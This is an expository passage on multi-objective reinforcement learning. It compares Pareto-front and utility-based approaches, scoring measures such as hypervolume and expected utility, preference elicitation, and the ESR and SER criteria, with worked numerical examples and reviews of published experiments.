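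Röpke and colleagues tested IPRO on three simulated tasks, with five runs each, using the standard algorithms A2C, PPO and DQN for the searches. One competitor, *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), trains a single network to aim for whichever trade-off the user requests, and is designed for tasks without randomness. Two others, GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning, learn the best policies for weighted sums of the objectives. The table shows each method's average error. The error is the distance from the worst-covered vector on the true front to the nearest vector found, measured in the objective where the two differ most. The true fronts are estimates pooled from the results of all the methods.

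| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3) | MO-Reacher (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades treasure against fuel, and the front has dents, so weighted-sum methods miss parts of it. In Minecart, a cart collects two ores and saves fuel. Its front has no dents, by design, and weighted-sum methods do best there. IPRO's results depend heavily on the learning algorithm, and it tends to need more training data than competing methods because it learns one policy at a time.

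A small error in the computed Pareto front limits how much utility a user can lose, even when the user's utility function is unknown. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* explains that if utility changes by at most L for each unit of distance between payoff vectors, an error of ε lowers any user's utility by at most ε√n·L, where n is the number of objectives. For the two best methods on Minecart, this bound is about 0.73L.

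### Scoring a front by hypervolume

The most common score for a front is its hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of all the points that dominate a chosen reference point and are dominated by some vector in the front. With three objectives it is a volume, and so on. If one set of vectors completely dominates another, it always has the higher hypervolume, which many other scores don't guarantee.

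The result depends on the reference point. From (0, 0), A and C enclose no area, and B accounts for the entire score of 16. From (−10, −10), the three options together score 316, and A and C alone account for 300 of that.

A higher score also needn't mean higher utility for users. With the reference point at (0, 0), adding B to A and C raises the score from 0 to 16, but nobody with a linear utility function gains anything. With the reference point at (−10, −10), A and C together score 300 and B alone scores 196, yet someone whose utility is the lower of the two objectives gets 0 from the first set and 4 from the second. Hayes and colleagues warn that a single vector at the extreme of the range can raise the score a lot even if it interests no user, and they recommend measures based on the user's utility instead.

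Thakar and colleagues use hypervolume to test MAPEX, a method that builds a front from policies already trained for one objective each. MAPEX finds a gap between neighbouring policies on the current front and computes weights that point to its middle. It then trains a new policy to imitate the saved actions that look best under those weights. The tests covered five simulated robots with two objectives each. On the one-legged Hopper, a rival method that started from the same trained policies needed about 100,000 new samples to reach scores that MAPEX reached with about 100.

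The final fronts are less impressive. Thakar and colleagues call them competitive, but on all five robots at least one rival trained from scratch had a higher hypervolume. On the two-legged Walker2d, a rival reached 6.5 million and MAPEX 3.1 million. MAPEX can't discover behaviour missing from the saved data, and Thakar and colleagues expect it to struggle when the original policies are as different as walking and crawling. It can get some trade-offs out of existing policies with little extra training, but the resulting front is weaker.

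Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether a program does what its user asks. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that takes the user's weights as an input with an ordinary one that ignores them. The agent that ignored the weights had the higher hypervolume in a battle game (1.33 against 0.37) and Snake (1.17 against 1.02), while the responsive agent had the higher hypervolume in Tetris (0.43 against 0.13). In the battle game and Snake, the agent that ignored the weights also had the higher average utility over many weights. A skilled agent that ignores the weights can therefore serve most users better than a less skilled one that responds to them, but someone who needs to steer the agent can't rely on hypervolume. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) adds that a program can earn a high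 hypervolume even if it gets close to the front only some of the time.

### Size, unwanted options and the burden of choosing

The most obvious objection is the amount of computation required. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) notes that fronts are typically large and computationally demanding, and links this to the trend towards utility functions. Defenders can reply that an approximation is enough. Roijers and colleagues describe the ε-approximate front, which contains, for every possible policy, a vector that is at most ε worse in any objective. In the 20-step example, 11 vectors can replace all 1,048,576 if ε is 0.1. Approximation works well for long horizons but less well for many objectives, as the growth in IPRO's searches from 19 to 3,439 illustrates.

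Roijers and colleagues also showed that users who judge policies by their average payoffs need the full front only when the planner has to offer several policies, utility may be non-linear, and randomising is not allowed. Otherwise the best policies for weighted sums are enough, randomly mixed if necessary. This is a strong argument against computing the front by default.

Fronts can also include options that almost nobody wants, such as A, a ride that scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort. Defenders can answer that users can delete such options later by setting a minimum for comfort, whereas restoring an option that the planner never computed means planning again. This is a good answer unless the minimum was known beforehand, in which case the work on A was wasted. Felten and colleagues point out that even the utility-based approach uses the Pareto front when nothing is known about the users,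 so the dispute is largely about how often that happens.

Removing dominated options can discard a good one if the list of objectives is incomplete. The train dominates the bus on speed and comfort, but the bus may be much cheaper, and a planner that ignores fares will delete it. Adding the fare as a third objective solves this problem and makes the front larger.

After the Pareto front is computed, someone still has to choose a vector from it. With two objectives, people can look at a curve, but Felten and colleagues note that fronts with many objectives are hard to visualise. Comparing real alternatives may be easier than comparing hypothetical weights when there are five alternatives, but probably not when there are five thousand. Software can help by showing a few well-spaced vectors first, then more near the user's favourite. A committee that has narrowed its options to A, B and C may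 still disagree about which one to adopt. Roijers and colleagues argue that whoever makes the final choice applies a utility function, even if it exists only in that person's head.

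## The case for starting from what is known about the user's utility

If the user makes the final choice by applying a utility function, anything known about that function can save the planner work. Suppose a commuter can choose among four rides with (speed, comfort) vectors of (10, 0), (7, 5), (3, 6) and (0, 9). No ride dominates another, so the Pareto front contains all four. But if her utility is a weighted sum, (3, 6) is never her best option, whatever her weights. If she also puts between 40% and 60% of the weight on speed, (7, 5) is always best and the planner can ignore the other three.

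In the utility-based approach, Roijers and colleagues derive the solution from what the planner knows about the utility function, which types of policy the user allows, and whether the user needs one policy or several. Sometimes the solution is the Pareto front, and the derivation then justifies computing it.

Hayes and colleagues turn the approach into a procedure with five steps:

1. Collect everything already known about the user's utility.
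2. Decide which types of policy to allow.
3. Derive the solution set from the first two steps.
4. Choose an algorithm that computes this set.
5. If the set contains several policies, design a way for the user to pick one.

Starting from what is known about the user's utility often helps. For example, if every objective is a quantity of a good that the user trades on an open market, utility is usually linear, with prices as weights.

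### Three scenarios

Roijers and colleagues describe three scenarios in which it is impossible, infeasible or undesirable to reduce everything to one number at the start.

In the unknown weights scenario, the weights become known only after planning. One example is the transport system with daily pollution prices. Another is Mining Day, which Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek used in 2015. A mining company has a van in each of several villages and decides every morning which mine to send each van to. The best plan depends on the prices of gold and silver, and the company wants to use the latest prices without waiting for a new calculation. It can compute in advance a set of plans that contains a best one for every combination of prices, then look up the right one each morning.

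In the decision support scenario, nobody writes the utility function down. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a seriously ill patient who cares about the chance of a cure and about side effects, but can't state a formula for every hypothetical trade-off. The planner computes the same kind of set as for the mining company, and the patient looks at the alternatives and chooses one.

In the known weights scenario, the planner has the complete utility function but can't easily use it to simplify the problem. If utility is non-linear, such as the product of the total payoffs, the state may have to record the payoffs received so far, which can create too many states to handle. Roijers and colleagues therefore recommend methods designed for vectors even in this case, although the user needs only one policy.

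### Which solution set follows

For users who judge policies by their average payoffs, the table gives the solution that Roijers and colleagues derive under each combination of assumptions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time.

| Utility function | Policies allowed | If the user needs one policy | If the user needs several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Deterministic or random | One deterministic stationary policy | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |
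| Increasing, perhaps non-linear | Deterministic only | One deterministic policy, which may change over time | Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, which may change over time |
| Increasing, perhaps non-linear | Random too | A random mixture of deterministic stationary policies | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies, from which to make mixtures |

A convex coverage set contains, for every choice of weights, a policy with the highest weighted sum. In symbols, for every weight vector **w** with non-negative entries that add up to 1, the set contains a policy π such that

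**w** · **V**(π) ≥ **w** · **V**(π′) for every allowed policy π′.

Deterministic stationary policies are enough for linear utility, because each choice of weights gives an ordinary Markov decision process. If there are finitely many states and actions, a finite convex coverage set exists, even though there are infinitely many possible weights.

A Pareto coverage set contains one policy for each vector on the Pareto front. Roijers and colleagues adapt White's 1982 example to show why policies that change over time belong in this set. The example has one state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action gives a discounted return of (10, 10). Alternating between the first two gives about (15.8, 14.2), which dominates it. A planner that searches only stationary policies would not find the alternating policy.

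When random policies are allowed, a user can mix the policies in a convex coverage set to get any weighted average of their expected vectors. The commuter, for example, can choose a policy at random before she leaves and follow it to the end. Suppose she wants as much speed as possible with an average comfort of at least 6. Without mixing, the best of the four rides for her is (3, 6). But if she takes (7, 5) with probability ¾ and (0, 9) with probability ¼, she gets an average of (5.25, 6), which dominates (3, 6).

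No policy can do better than all such mixtures. On a graph, the mixtures of neighbouring policies form a bent line from (0, 9) through (7, 5) to (10, 0). A policy with a vector beyond this line would have a higher weighted sum than all three rides for some choice of weights, which contradicts the definition of a convex coverage set. The policies must be neighbours, because an even mixture of (10, 0) and (0, 9) averages (5, 4.5), which (7, 5) dominates.

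The mixture guarantees only an average, and the commuter gets a speed of 0 on a quarter of her trips. If she cares about each trip separately, the last row of the table doesn't apply to her.

A planner may also know something about utility beyond the fact that it is increasing, without knowing that it is linear. For example, the user may prefer fairness between objectives, so that for the same total payoff, a smaller difference between the payoffs is better. The planner can then replace each vector with its Lorenz vector, which lists the lowest payoff, then the sum of the two lowest, and so on. For the four rides, the Lorenz vectors are (0, 10), (5, 12), (3, 9) and (0, 9). The second dominates the others, so only (7, 5) is left. Roijers and colleagues warn that fairness is a strong assumption, and it makes sense only if the objectives have comparable units.

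### How to find a convex coverage set

There are infinitely many possible weights, so a planner can't try them all. In 2013, Roijers and colleagues thought it might be possible to find a complete set with finitely many runs of a single-objective planner, but that this would be a nontrivial result. Two years later, Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek presented an algorithm that does this, Optimistic Linear Support, which they based on Cheng's 1988 method for planning with incomplete information.

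In the example with four rides, let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on comfort. The algorithm starts without a list of the rides and can only call an ordinary planner, which returns the best ride for a given weight. It tries the extreme weights first. At w = 1 the planner returns (10, 0), and at w = 0 it returns (0, 9). These two rides have scores of 10w and 9(1 − w), which are equal at w = 9/19. This is a corner weight, where the best ride found so far changes. The algorithm calls the planner at this weight and gets (7, 5), whose score is 5 + 2w.

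The new ride ties with (0, 9) at w = 4/11 and with (10, 0) at w = 5/8, so these are the new corner weights. The planner finds nothing better at either weight, so the search ends.

| Weight on speed | Highest score known before the search | Highest score found | New ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10 | (10, 0) |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | (0, 9) |
| 9/19 | 4.74 | 5.95 | (7, 5) |
| 4/11 | 5.73 | 5.73 | none |
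| 5/8 | 6.25 | 6.25 | none |

The ride (3, 6) scores 4.58, 4.91 and 4.13 at the three corner weights, so the search never returns it. It is on the Pareto front but outside the convex coverage set.

Checking the corners is enough because each ride's score changes linearly with w. Between two neighbouring corners, the best known score is a straight line, and so is the score of any undiscovered ride. If the undiscovered ride scores higher anywhere between the corners, it also scores higher at one of them. The argument extends to more objectives. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) explains that the weights for which a given vector is best form a convex region, and that it is enough to solve the problem at the extreme points of these regions.

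The algorithm is optimistic because it estimates the most each search could gain. After the first two searches, no ride can have a speed above 10 or a comfort above 9. An imaginary ride of (10, 9) would score 9.47 at w = 9/19, which is 4.74 more than the best ride found so far. After the algorithm finds (7, 5), the largest possible gain is 0.93 at 4/11 and 0.86 at 5/8. A user willing to accept an error of 1 could therefore stop after three searches. Otherwise, the algorithm continues with the corner where the possible gain is largest relative to the optimistic score, here 4/11.

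Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek tested the algorithm on randomly generated problems in which many agents had to coordinate. With two objectives and 110 agents, it found the complete set of about 45 vectors in 71 seconds on average. When they allowed an error of 1%, it found about 5 vectors in 1.3 seconds. Convex coverage sets can also be far smaller than Pareto fronts. In problems with 30 agents and five objectives, Pareto fronts averaged 51,745 vectors, while convex coverage sets averaged 1,575.

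But the number of corner weights grows quickly with the number of objectives. With five objectives, Optimistic Linear Support, even when it was allowed an error of 10%, was slower than a method that computes the same set by pruning vectors during planning. So it is most useful when there are two or three objectives and each run of the planner takes a long time.

The algorithm also needs a planner that returns the best policy for each weight. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) makes the same assumption in its proof that GPI-LS, one of the weighted-sum methods in the comparison with IPRO, finds a complete set in finitely many steps. Learning programs often fail to return the best policy. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses a version of Optimistic Linear Support with neural networks,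 where a search may find nothing new only because training went badly.

### Scoring a set by its users' utility

Planners can compare sets of policies by how much utility users get from them. If the users have linear utility functions and their weights follow a known distribution, the expected utility of a set F is

EU(F) = E[max **w** · **v**],

where the maximum is over the vectors **v** in F and the average E is over the users' weights **w**. Each user picks the best policy in the set for their own weights, and the score averages the results. Felten and colleagues use this measure alongside hypervolume.

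If all weights on speed between 0 and 1 are equally common, the set with (10, 0), (7, 5) and (0, 9) has an expected utility of 7.29. Adding (3, 6) would raise the hypervolume but not the expected utility, because no user with linear utility would choose that ride.

The result depends on the assumed distribution of weights. If all weights are equally common, the two extreme rides together score 7.13 and (7, 5) alone scores 6. If all users have weights between 0.4 and 0.6, (7, 5) still scores 6 but the two extreme rides score 5.26. A researcher who knows little about the users may therefore rank the sets wrongly. The formula also leaves out users with non-linear utility, such as the commuter who would choose (3, 6) when she can't randomise.

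### Learning the function by asking

Once a coverage set exists, someone has to pick a policy from it, and software can help by asking questions. In Keeney's interviews, people had to give exact points of indifference between hypothetical outcomes, whereas in most newer methods the user says which of two attainable options they prefer.

Which question is worth asking depends on what the planner still needs to know. Suppose the commuter has linear utility and every weight on speed is equally likely. If she prefers (10, 0) to (7, 5), her weight is above 5/8, so (10, 0) is her best ride and the planner can stop asking. If she prefers (7, 5), one more question, comparing (7, 5) with (0, 9), identifies her best ride. Asking her to compare (3, 6) with (0, 9) would reveal whether her weight is above ½, but either answer would leave two rides that could be her best.

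People also make mistakes, so ruling out an option because of one answer is risky. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, keep a probability distribution over the parameters of the utility function and update it after each comparison, so later answers can correct a mistake. In the commuter's case, the probability that her weight is above 4/11 starts at 64%. If her answers are right nine times out of ten and she says she prefers (7, 5) to (0, 9), it rises to 94%.

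Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, don't require the planner to know the function's formula. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each payoff vector an estimated utility and a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The next option they show to the user is the one with the highest expected improvement,

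E[max(0, u(**v**) − u\*)],

where u\* is the utility of the best option so far. An option can rank high because its estimated utility is high or because the estimate is very uncertain. The system shows only attainable options, so it doesn't raise false hopes or waste questions.

The model adds imaginary answers that reflect the assumption that utility is increasing. In these answers, each option loses to an ideal vector, which combines the best value of every objective, and beats a vector that combines the worst values. The model also starts from the guess that utility is linear with equal weights. In simulations with five objectives, this guess helped at first, but keeping it throughout eventually led to worse choices than not using it at all. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore drop the guess after five questions and keep the imaginary answers, which are always correct if utility is increasing.

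They also compared types of question. In a pairwise comparison, the user chooses between the current favourite and a new option. In a ranking, the user places each new option in an ordered list of all the earlier ones. Averaged over 100 simulated runs, ranking generally led to the highest utility and pairwise comparison to the lowest, especially when answers were noisy. Each simulated utility function was a sum of separate functions, one for each objective, so the test didn't include users for whom the objectives complement each other.

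The advantage was smaller with real people. Fifty online participants compared job offers that differed in salary, probation time and days of work from home. They had one minute for each type of question, enough to answer about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 rankings. All question types led to similar utility, though more participants preferred ranking. The participants followed a written description of someone else's preferences, so the researchers could calculate the utility of each choice, but the experiment didn't test how well people know their own preferences.

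Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then used the system for a real decision. A simulation of a busy area at rush hour had measured 256 traffic-light settings on 11 objectives, such as delays and queue lengths in different directions. Removing dominated settings left 75. The experts needed 22 and 20 pairwise questions before they were satisfied, but only 8 and 12 rankings. They chose the same setting when ranking but different ones when answering pairwise questions, and both preferred ranking. This shows that people can search a front with 11 objectives in a few minutes, but it doesn't show that the experts found the best setting, because nobody knows their true utilities.

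### Learning the objectives themselves

All these methods assume that the payoff vectors are available. Sometimes people can recognise good behaviour but can't define a numerical reward for it. Programs can then learn rewards from comparisons between recordings of behaviour. The usual statistical tool is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers recording A to recording B is

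exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the total reward of a recording. The program adjusts its reward function until the model fits the answers.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several teachers with conflicting preferences. In the paper's example, ordinary operators can judge whether a robot placed an object correctly, but only an expert can judge the grip or long-term wear. LEMUR learns a separate reward function for each teacher, then trains a set of policies that weight the teachers differently, so each user can choose one. In tests on a simulated lunar lander, two walking robots and a robot arm that closes a drawer, with five runs each, LEMUR outperformed the methods it was compared with, including those that merge all the feedback into one reward.

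Keeping the teachers' preferences separate preserves trade-offs that a merged reward would hide. But LEMUR also requires each teacher's weights on the underlying objectives. Teachers must judge some pairs under slightly different weights, which a simulated teacher can do exactly but a person might find hard.

Most such methods also assume that people can always answer. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) allow four answers: the first recording is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. They treat cases where someone can't decide as evidence that the objectives conflict, whereas earlier methods usually discard those cases.

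In their model, each recording has a vector of utilities, and **δ** is the difference between the two vectors. The model gives each answer a score, and answers with higher scores are more likely:

- The score for "first is better" is half the sum of the entries of **δ**, and the score for "second is better" is minus that amount.
- The score for "equally good" is a constant α.
- The score for "incomparable" is γ√d · std(**δ**) + β, where d is the number of objectives, std is the standard deviation, and β and γ are constants.

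Suppose α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1. If the first recording is better by 4 on both objectives, the probability of "first is better" is about 94%. If it is better by 4 on one and worse by 4 on the other, the probability of "incomparable" is about 98%.

This flexibility makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers sensibly in extreme cases has a convex loss function (a bowl-shaped measure of error, on which training can't get stuck in a merely local minimum). Their bound on the learning error therefore includes a term that doesn't vanish. They also assume the designer knows the number of objectives.

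### Missing, unstable and misreported functions

Someone who finds two options incomparable doesn't have a single utility function that ranks everything. If the commuter can't choose between two rides, and still can't when one becomes slightly more comfortable, she isn't indifferent between them. Someone who can always choose may also lack a utility function, as with lexicographic preferences. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) describes the theory as incomplete, but notes that most methods assume a utility function exists. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024) had already asked which preferences such functions can express. Learning from comparisons depends on similar assumptions. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement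 Learning* (2025) assumes that people's answers are consistent and transitive, and acknowledges that in practice they may not be.

Preferences can also change. Zintgraf and colleagues note that people's numerical ratings vary with their mood and even the weather. Partly for this reason, the researchers ask for comparisons instead. A coverage set helps with lasting changes. If the commuter's weight on speed rises from 0.5 to 0.7, she can switch from (7, 5) to (10, 0) without replanning, which raises her utility under the new weight from 6.4 to 7. Hayes and colleagues added scenarios for users whose preferences change over time and for users who review their choice before acting on it. A review may reveal a missing objective. A city that controls traffic to limit total pollution may discover high pollution around a school, and then has to add an objective and plan again.

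But switching policies can be expensive. Hayes and colleagues discuss governments that plan military purchases over decades, during which a new government may bring new priorities. Changing the plan brings financial penalties and retraining costs, and can leave the forces temporarily unbalanced. A coverage set lists the best policies for each set of preferences, but doesn't by itself include the expense and disruption of switching between them.

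Users may misreport their preferences deliberately as well as by mistake. Suppose two commuters share a vehicle and the planner averages their reported weights on speed. Their true weights are 0.5 and 0.8, so the average is 0.65 and the planner chooses (10, 0). The first commuter prefers (7, 5) and can get it by reporting 0.4, which lowers the average to 0.6. The elicitation methods above treat errors as random, so they would treat consistent exaggeration as a real preference. Someone who chooses only for herself has no reason to exaggerate, so this objection matters mainly for groups.

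Defenders reply to all three problems that the planner should use only what is known about the user's utility. If that is only that utility is increasing, the planner returns the Pareto front, which also contains the favourite of a commuter with lexicographic preferences and allows for incomparable options. This is a good reply to the objection that the approach requires a complete utility function, but it doesn't protect a user when a guess about her utility is treated as known. If the planner wrongly assumes linear utility and the commuter can't randomise, it will never show her (3, 6), even if she would have chosen that ride.

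Roijers and colleagues point out that if the planner can't even assume that utility is increasing, and has no other assumption to use, it can't discard any policy.

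## Whether to apply the utility function before or after averaging

Even when the user's utility function is known exactly, a planner must apply it either before or after averaging the payoffs, and the results can differ. Suppose a commuter's rides have payoffs of (0, 2) and (2, 0) in speed and comfort on alternate days, and her utility is the product of the two. Her utility is 0 every day, so her average utility is also 0. But her average payoff vector is (1, 1), which has a utility of 1.

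The first calculation follows the criterion of expected scalarised returns (ESR), which applies the utility function to the result of each run of a policy and then takes the average. The second follows scalarised expected returns (SER), which averages the payoff vectors and then applies the function. If **G** is the total payoff vector of one run, the scores of a policy π are

ESR: E[u(**G**) | π]

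SER: u(E[**G** | π]).

With linear utility, the ESR and SER scores are equal. If u is concave, Jensen's inequality gives E[u(**G**)] ≤ u(E[**G**]), so the ESR score is never above the SER score. If u is convex, the inequality is reversed. With the sum of squares, which is convex, the alternating commuter scores 4 under ESR and 2 under SER.

The product is neither concave nor convex, but there is an exact formula for the difference:

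E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + Cov(x, y).

The covariance is negative if fast rides tend to be uncomfortable. It is −1 for the alternating commuter. An even chance of (1, 1) or (3, 3) has a covariance of +1, so its ESR score is 5 and its SER score is 4.

The criteria also require different information about the user. SER depends only on how u ranks vectors, so replacing the product by its square root never changes the best policy, but it can under ESR. With the product, the even chance of (1, 1) or (3, 3) has an expected utility of 5, which beats 4.41 for a certain (2.1, 2.1). With the square root, the gamble has an expected utility of 2, which loses to 2.1 for the certain option. Anyone using ESR therefore has to ask the user about gambles, as Keeney did, and not only about sure outcomes.

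### One treatment or many commutes

The usual advice is to use ESR for a policy that someone follows once and SER for one that they follow many times. Rodriguez-Soto illustrates ESR with a patient who may have only one chance to choose a treatment, and SER with a commuter who follows a navigation system every day and cares about her average travel time over months or years. Mertens and colleagues give another example for SER, a company that processes large numbers of videos a day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay.

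This advice works for the patient and the video company, but the number of repetitions isn't always enough to choose a criterion. A hospital may give the same treatment to 10,000 people, but if it cares how each patient fares, ESR is still the right criterion, because one patient's cure doesn't make up for another's side effects. In the navigation example, both criteria give the same answer, because average travel time is linear in the time of each trip. They differ only if the commuter has a non-linear utility over several objectives. The right criterion then depends on whether a good result on one day can offset a bad one on another. Money saved on Monday can pay for a taxi on Tuesday, but arriving early on Monday doesn't make up for missing a meeting on Tuesday.

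A better test is whether a surplus in one run can make up for a shortfall in another. Sometimes it can do so only partly. Mertens and colleagues describe a company that wants a low average time per order to limit its costs, and also wants to avoid very long waits for individual customers, who may write bad reviews. Neither criterion alone covers both concerns.

### How repetition links the two criteria

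Payoffs may also be pooled over a limited number of runs, such as the working days in a month. Take the options A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4) and C = (0, 10) from the discussion of Pareto fronts, and a user whose utility is the minimum of the two payoffs. In each of n rounds, a fair coin chooses between A and C, and the user applies the minimum to her average payoff over all the rounds. If A comes up K times, her utility is

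min(10K/n, 10(n − K)/n).

After one round, the utility of the average payoff is always 0. After two rounds, it is 5 if A and C have come up once each and 0 otherwise. The first case has probability ½, so the expected utility is 2.5. For any even n, the expected utility is 5 × (1 − q), where q is the probability that A and C come up equally often.

| Rounds | Expected utility of the coin | Utility of always choosing B |
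|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.77 | 4 |
| 16 | 4.02 | 4 |
| 100 | 4.60 | 4 |
| Limit | 5 | 4 |

The coin overtakes B at 16 rounds. When the number of rounds n is large, the coin's expected utility is about 4/√n below 5, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

With one round, this calculation is ESR. As n grows, the average payoff approaches (5, 5) by the law of large numbers, and the expected utility approaches the coin's SER score. The same happens with any continuous utility function and bounded payoffs, so SER is the limit of ESR when payoffs are averaged over more and more independent runs.

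Both conditions matter. If the user applies the minimum to each round separately, her expected utility stays at 0 however many rounds there are. It also stays at 0 if one toss decides all the rounds, because the average payoff is then the same as the payoff from a single round.

Someone whose payoffs are pooled may not need to flip a coin. Alternating between A and C gives an average of (5, 5) after two rounds, without risk. With three rounds, choosing A, B and C once each gives an average of about (4.67, 4.67), which is also better than choosing B every time. But she has to keep track of her past choices. For similar reasons, the ESR planning method of Peng, Tian and Fain takes account of the time and the payoffs so far.

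### Applying the function at every step

A planner can also apply the utility function to each step's reward and add up the results. Mertens and colleagues call this criterion returns of scalarised rewards:

E[u(**r**₁) + γu(**r**₂) + γ²u(**r**₃) + … | π].

Applying the utility function to each step's reward vector, before any averaging, suits harms that depend on a single moment. For example, the risk of injury in a car rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many light knocks don't add up to one severe crash. This criterion also makes planning easy, since u(**r**) is a scalar reward that standard algorithms can maximise.

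The three criteria can each select a different policy. In the table, a trip has two legs, utility is the minimum, and there is no discounting.

| Payoffs on the two legs | Per step | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) on both | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (10, 0), then (0, 10) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| By one coin toss, (12, 0) on both or (0, 12) on both | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The first trip is best for someone who needs speed and comfort at every moment. The second is best if a comfortable leg makes up for an uncomfortable one on the same trip, and the third if good trips make up for bad ones.

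### A schedule for toxic work

Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can involve all of these timescales. A toxic substance may do harm through one large dose, a month's total or years of exposure. In their simulation, a company assigns three workers to three tasks every day for 30 days. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the workers have skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. A worker's daily dose is (1 − skill) × toxicity plus random noise, with a minimum of 0. Without the noise, the most toxic task gives the most skilled worker a dose of 17.5 and the least skilled worker 56.

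Each worker's utility falls from 1 to 0 along an S-shaped curve as the dose rises. The daily curve passes ½ at a dose of 25 and the monthly curve at 400. The monthly utility of the whole company is

Σᵢ 1 / (1 + exp(0.02(Dᵢ − 400))),

where Dᵢ is worker i's dose for the month. ESR applies this formula to each month's doses, and SER applies it to the average monthly doses. The per-step criterion uses the daily curve. A new combined criterion multiplies the monthly utilities under ESR and SER by the average daily utility.

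The researchers used a different learning algorithm for each criterion and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The learned policies were very different:

- Under ESR, the workers switched tasks so that everyone's monthly dose stayed near 400, although some daily doses were above 25.
- Under SER, workers 1 and 2 rotated and stayed below 400, while worker 3, the least skilled, took far more.
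- Under the per-step criterion, the workers mostly stayed on the tasks that matched their skills.
- Under the combined criterion, worker 3 did the most toxic task even more often than under SER.

Mertens and colleagues had expected SER to spread exposure as evenly as possible. They interpret the sacrifice of worker 3 as a sign that the company can't keep everyone safe and needs more staff or better protection, a problem it might miss if it looked only at ESR or the per-step criterion.

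The formulas suggest a different explanation. The next table shows simplified versions of the schedules that leave out the noise, so each has the same monthly utility under ESR as under SER.

| Schedule | Average daily utility | Monthly utility | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most skilled worker always on the most toxic task, least skilled on the safest | 2.98 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
| Worker 3 always on the most toxic task, the others alternating | 2.00 | 1.97 | 7.8 |
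| Every worker at exactly 400 for the month | at most 3 | 1.50 | at most 6.8 |

Balancing the doses has the lowest monthly utility, so it shouldn't be the best policy under ESR. Sacrificing worker 3 has a lower combined score than matching tasks to skills, so it shouldn't be the best policy under the combined criterion. Noise changes the figures but not these rankings. The differences between the learned policies may therefore come from the learning algorithms as much as from the criteria.

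The sacrifice also depends on the utility function. Once a worker's exposure is far above 400, more exposure hardly lowers the sum, so concentrating the harm on one person keeps the sum higher. If the company's utility were that of its worst-off worker, sacrificing anyone would bring it down to almost 0.

Mertens and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and their argument that harm can occur on several timescales at once doesn't depend on it. The experiment used one invented company and three seeds, so it is weak evidence about which policies the criteria lead to in practice.

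### Keeping the whole distribution

If the planner doesn't know the utility function, the choice of criterion affects which policies it can safely discard. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who wants a balance between effectiveness and comfort, and whose utility is the product of the two. One treatment gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and the other always gives (0.45, 0.45). The first has an average of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the second, so a Pareto front of average payoffs leaves the second out. But the first treatment's expected utility is 0 and the second's is 0.2025, so a patient who will be treated only once should choose the second.

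To keep such policies, Röpke and colleagues compare whole probability distributions of payoffs. For any vector **v**, let F(**v**) be the probability that a policy's payoff is no higher than **v** in every objective. One policy distributionally dominates another if its F is never higher and its distribution for at least one objective, taken separately, is strictly better. The distributional undominated set contains every policy that no other policy distributionally dominates. It includes both treatments and always includes the whole Pareto front, so it covers users with strictly increasing utility under SER.

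Mertens and colleagues write that, in theory, the set contains all optimal policies under both criteria. The guarantee for ESR is narrower than that. For two objectives, Röpke and colleagues prove it for increasing functions with

∂²u/∂x∂y ≤ 0,

which means that more of one objective never makes the other more valuable. This includes additive functions and those, like Woodward-Clyde's, in which objectives substitute for each other. It excludes the product, the patient's own utility function, for which the derivative is 1.

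The restriction matters because the set can omit the best policy for a user who needs both objectives at once. For example, an even chance of (1.1, 0) or (0, 1.1) distributionally dominates an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0), so the set omits the second gamble. But if utility is the product or the minimum of the two objectives, the second gamble has an expected utility of ½ and the first has 0.

The set can also be very large. Röpke and colleagues computed it for randomly generated problems with two objectives, five of each size. The table shows averages.

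| Problem | Policies in the set | Share on the Pareto front | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 2 actions, 3 steps | 13 | 40% | 1 minute |
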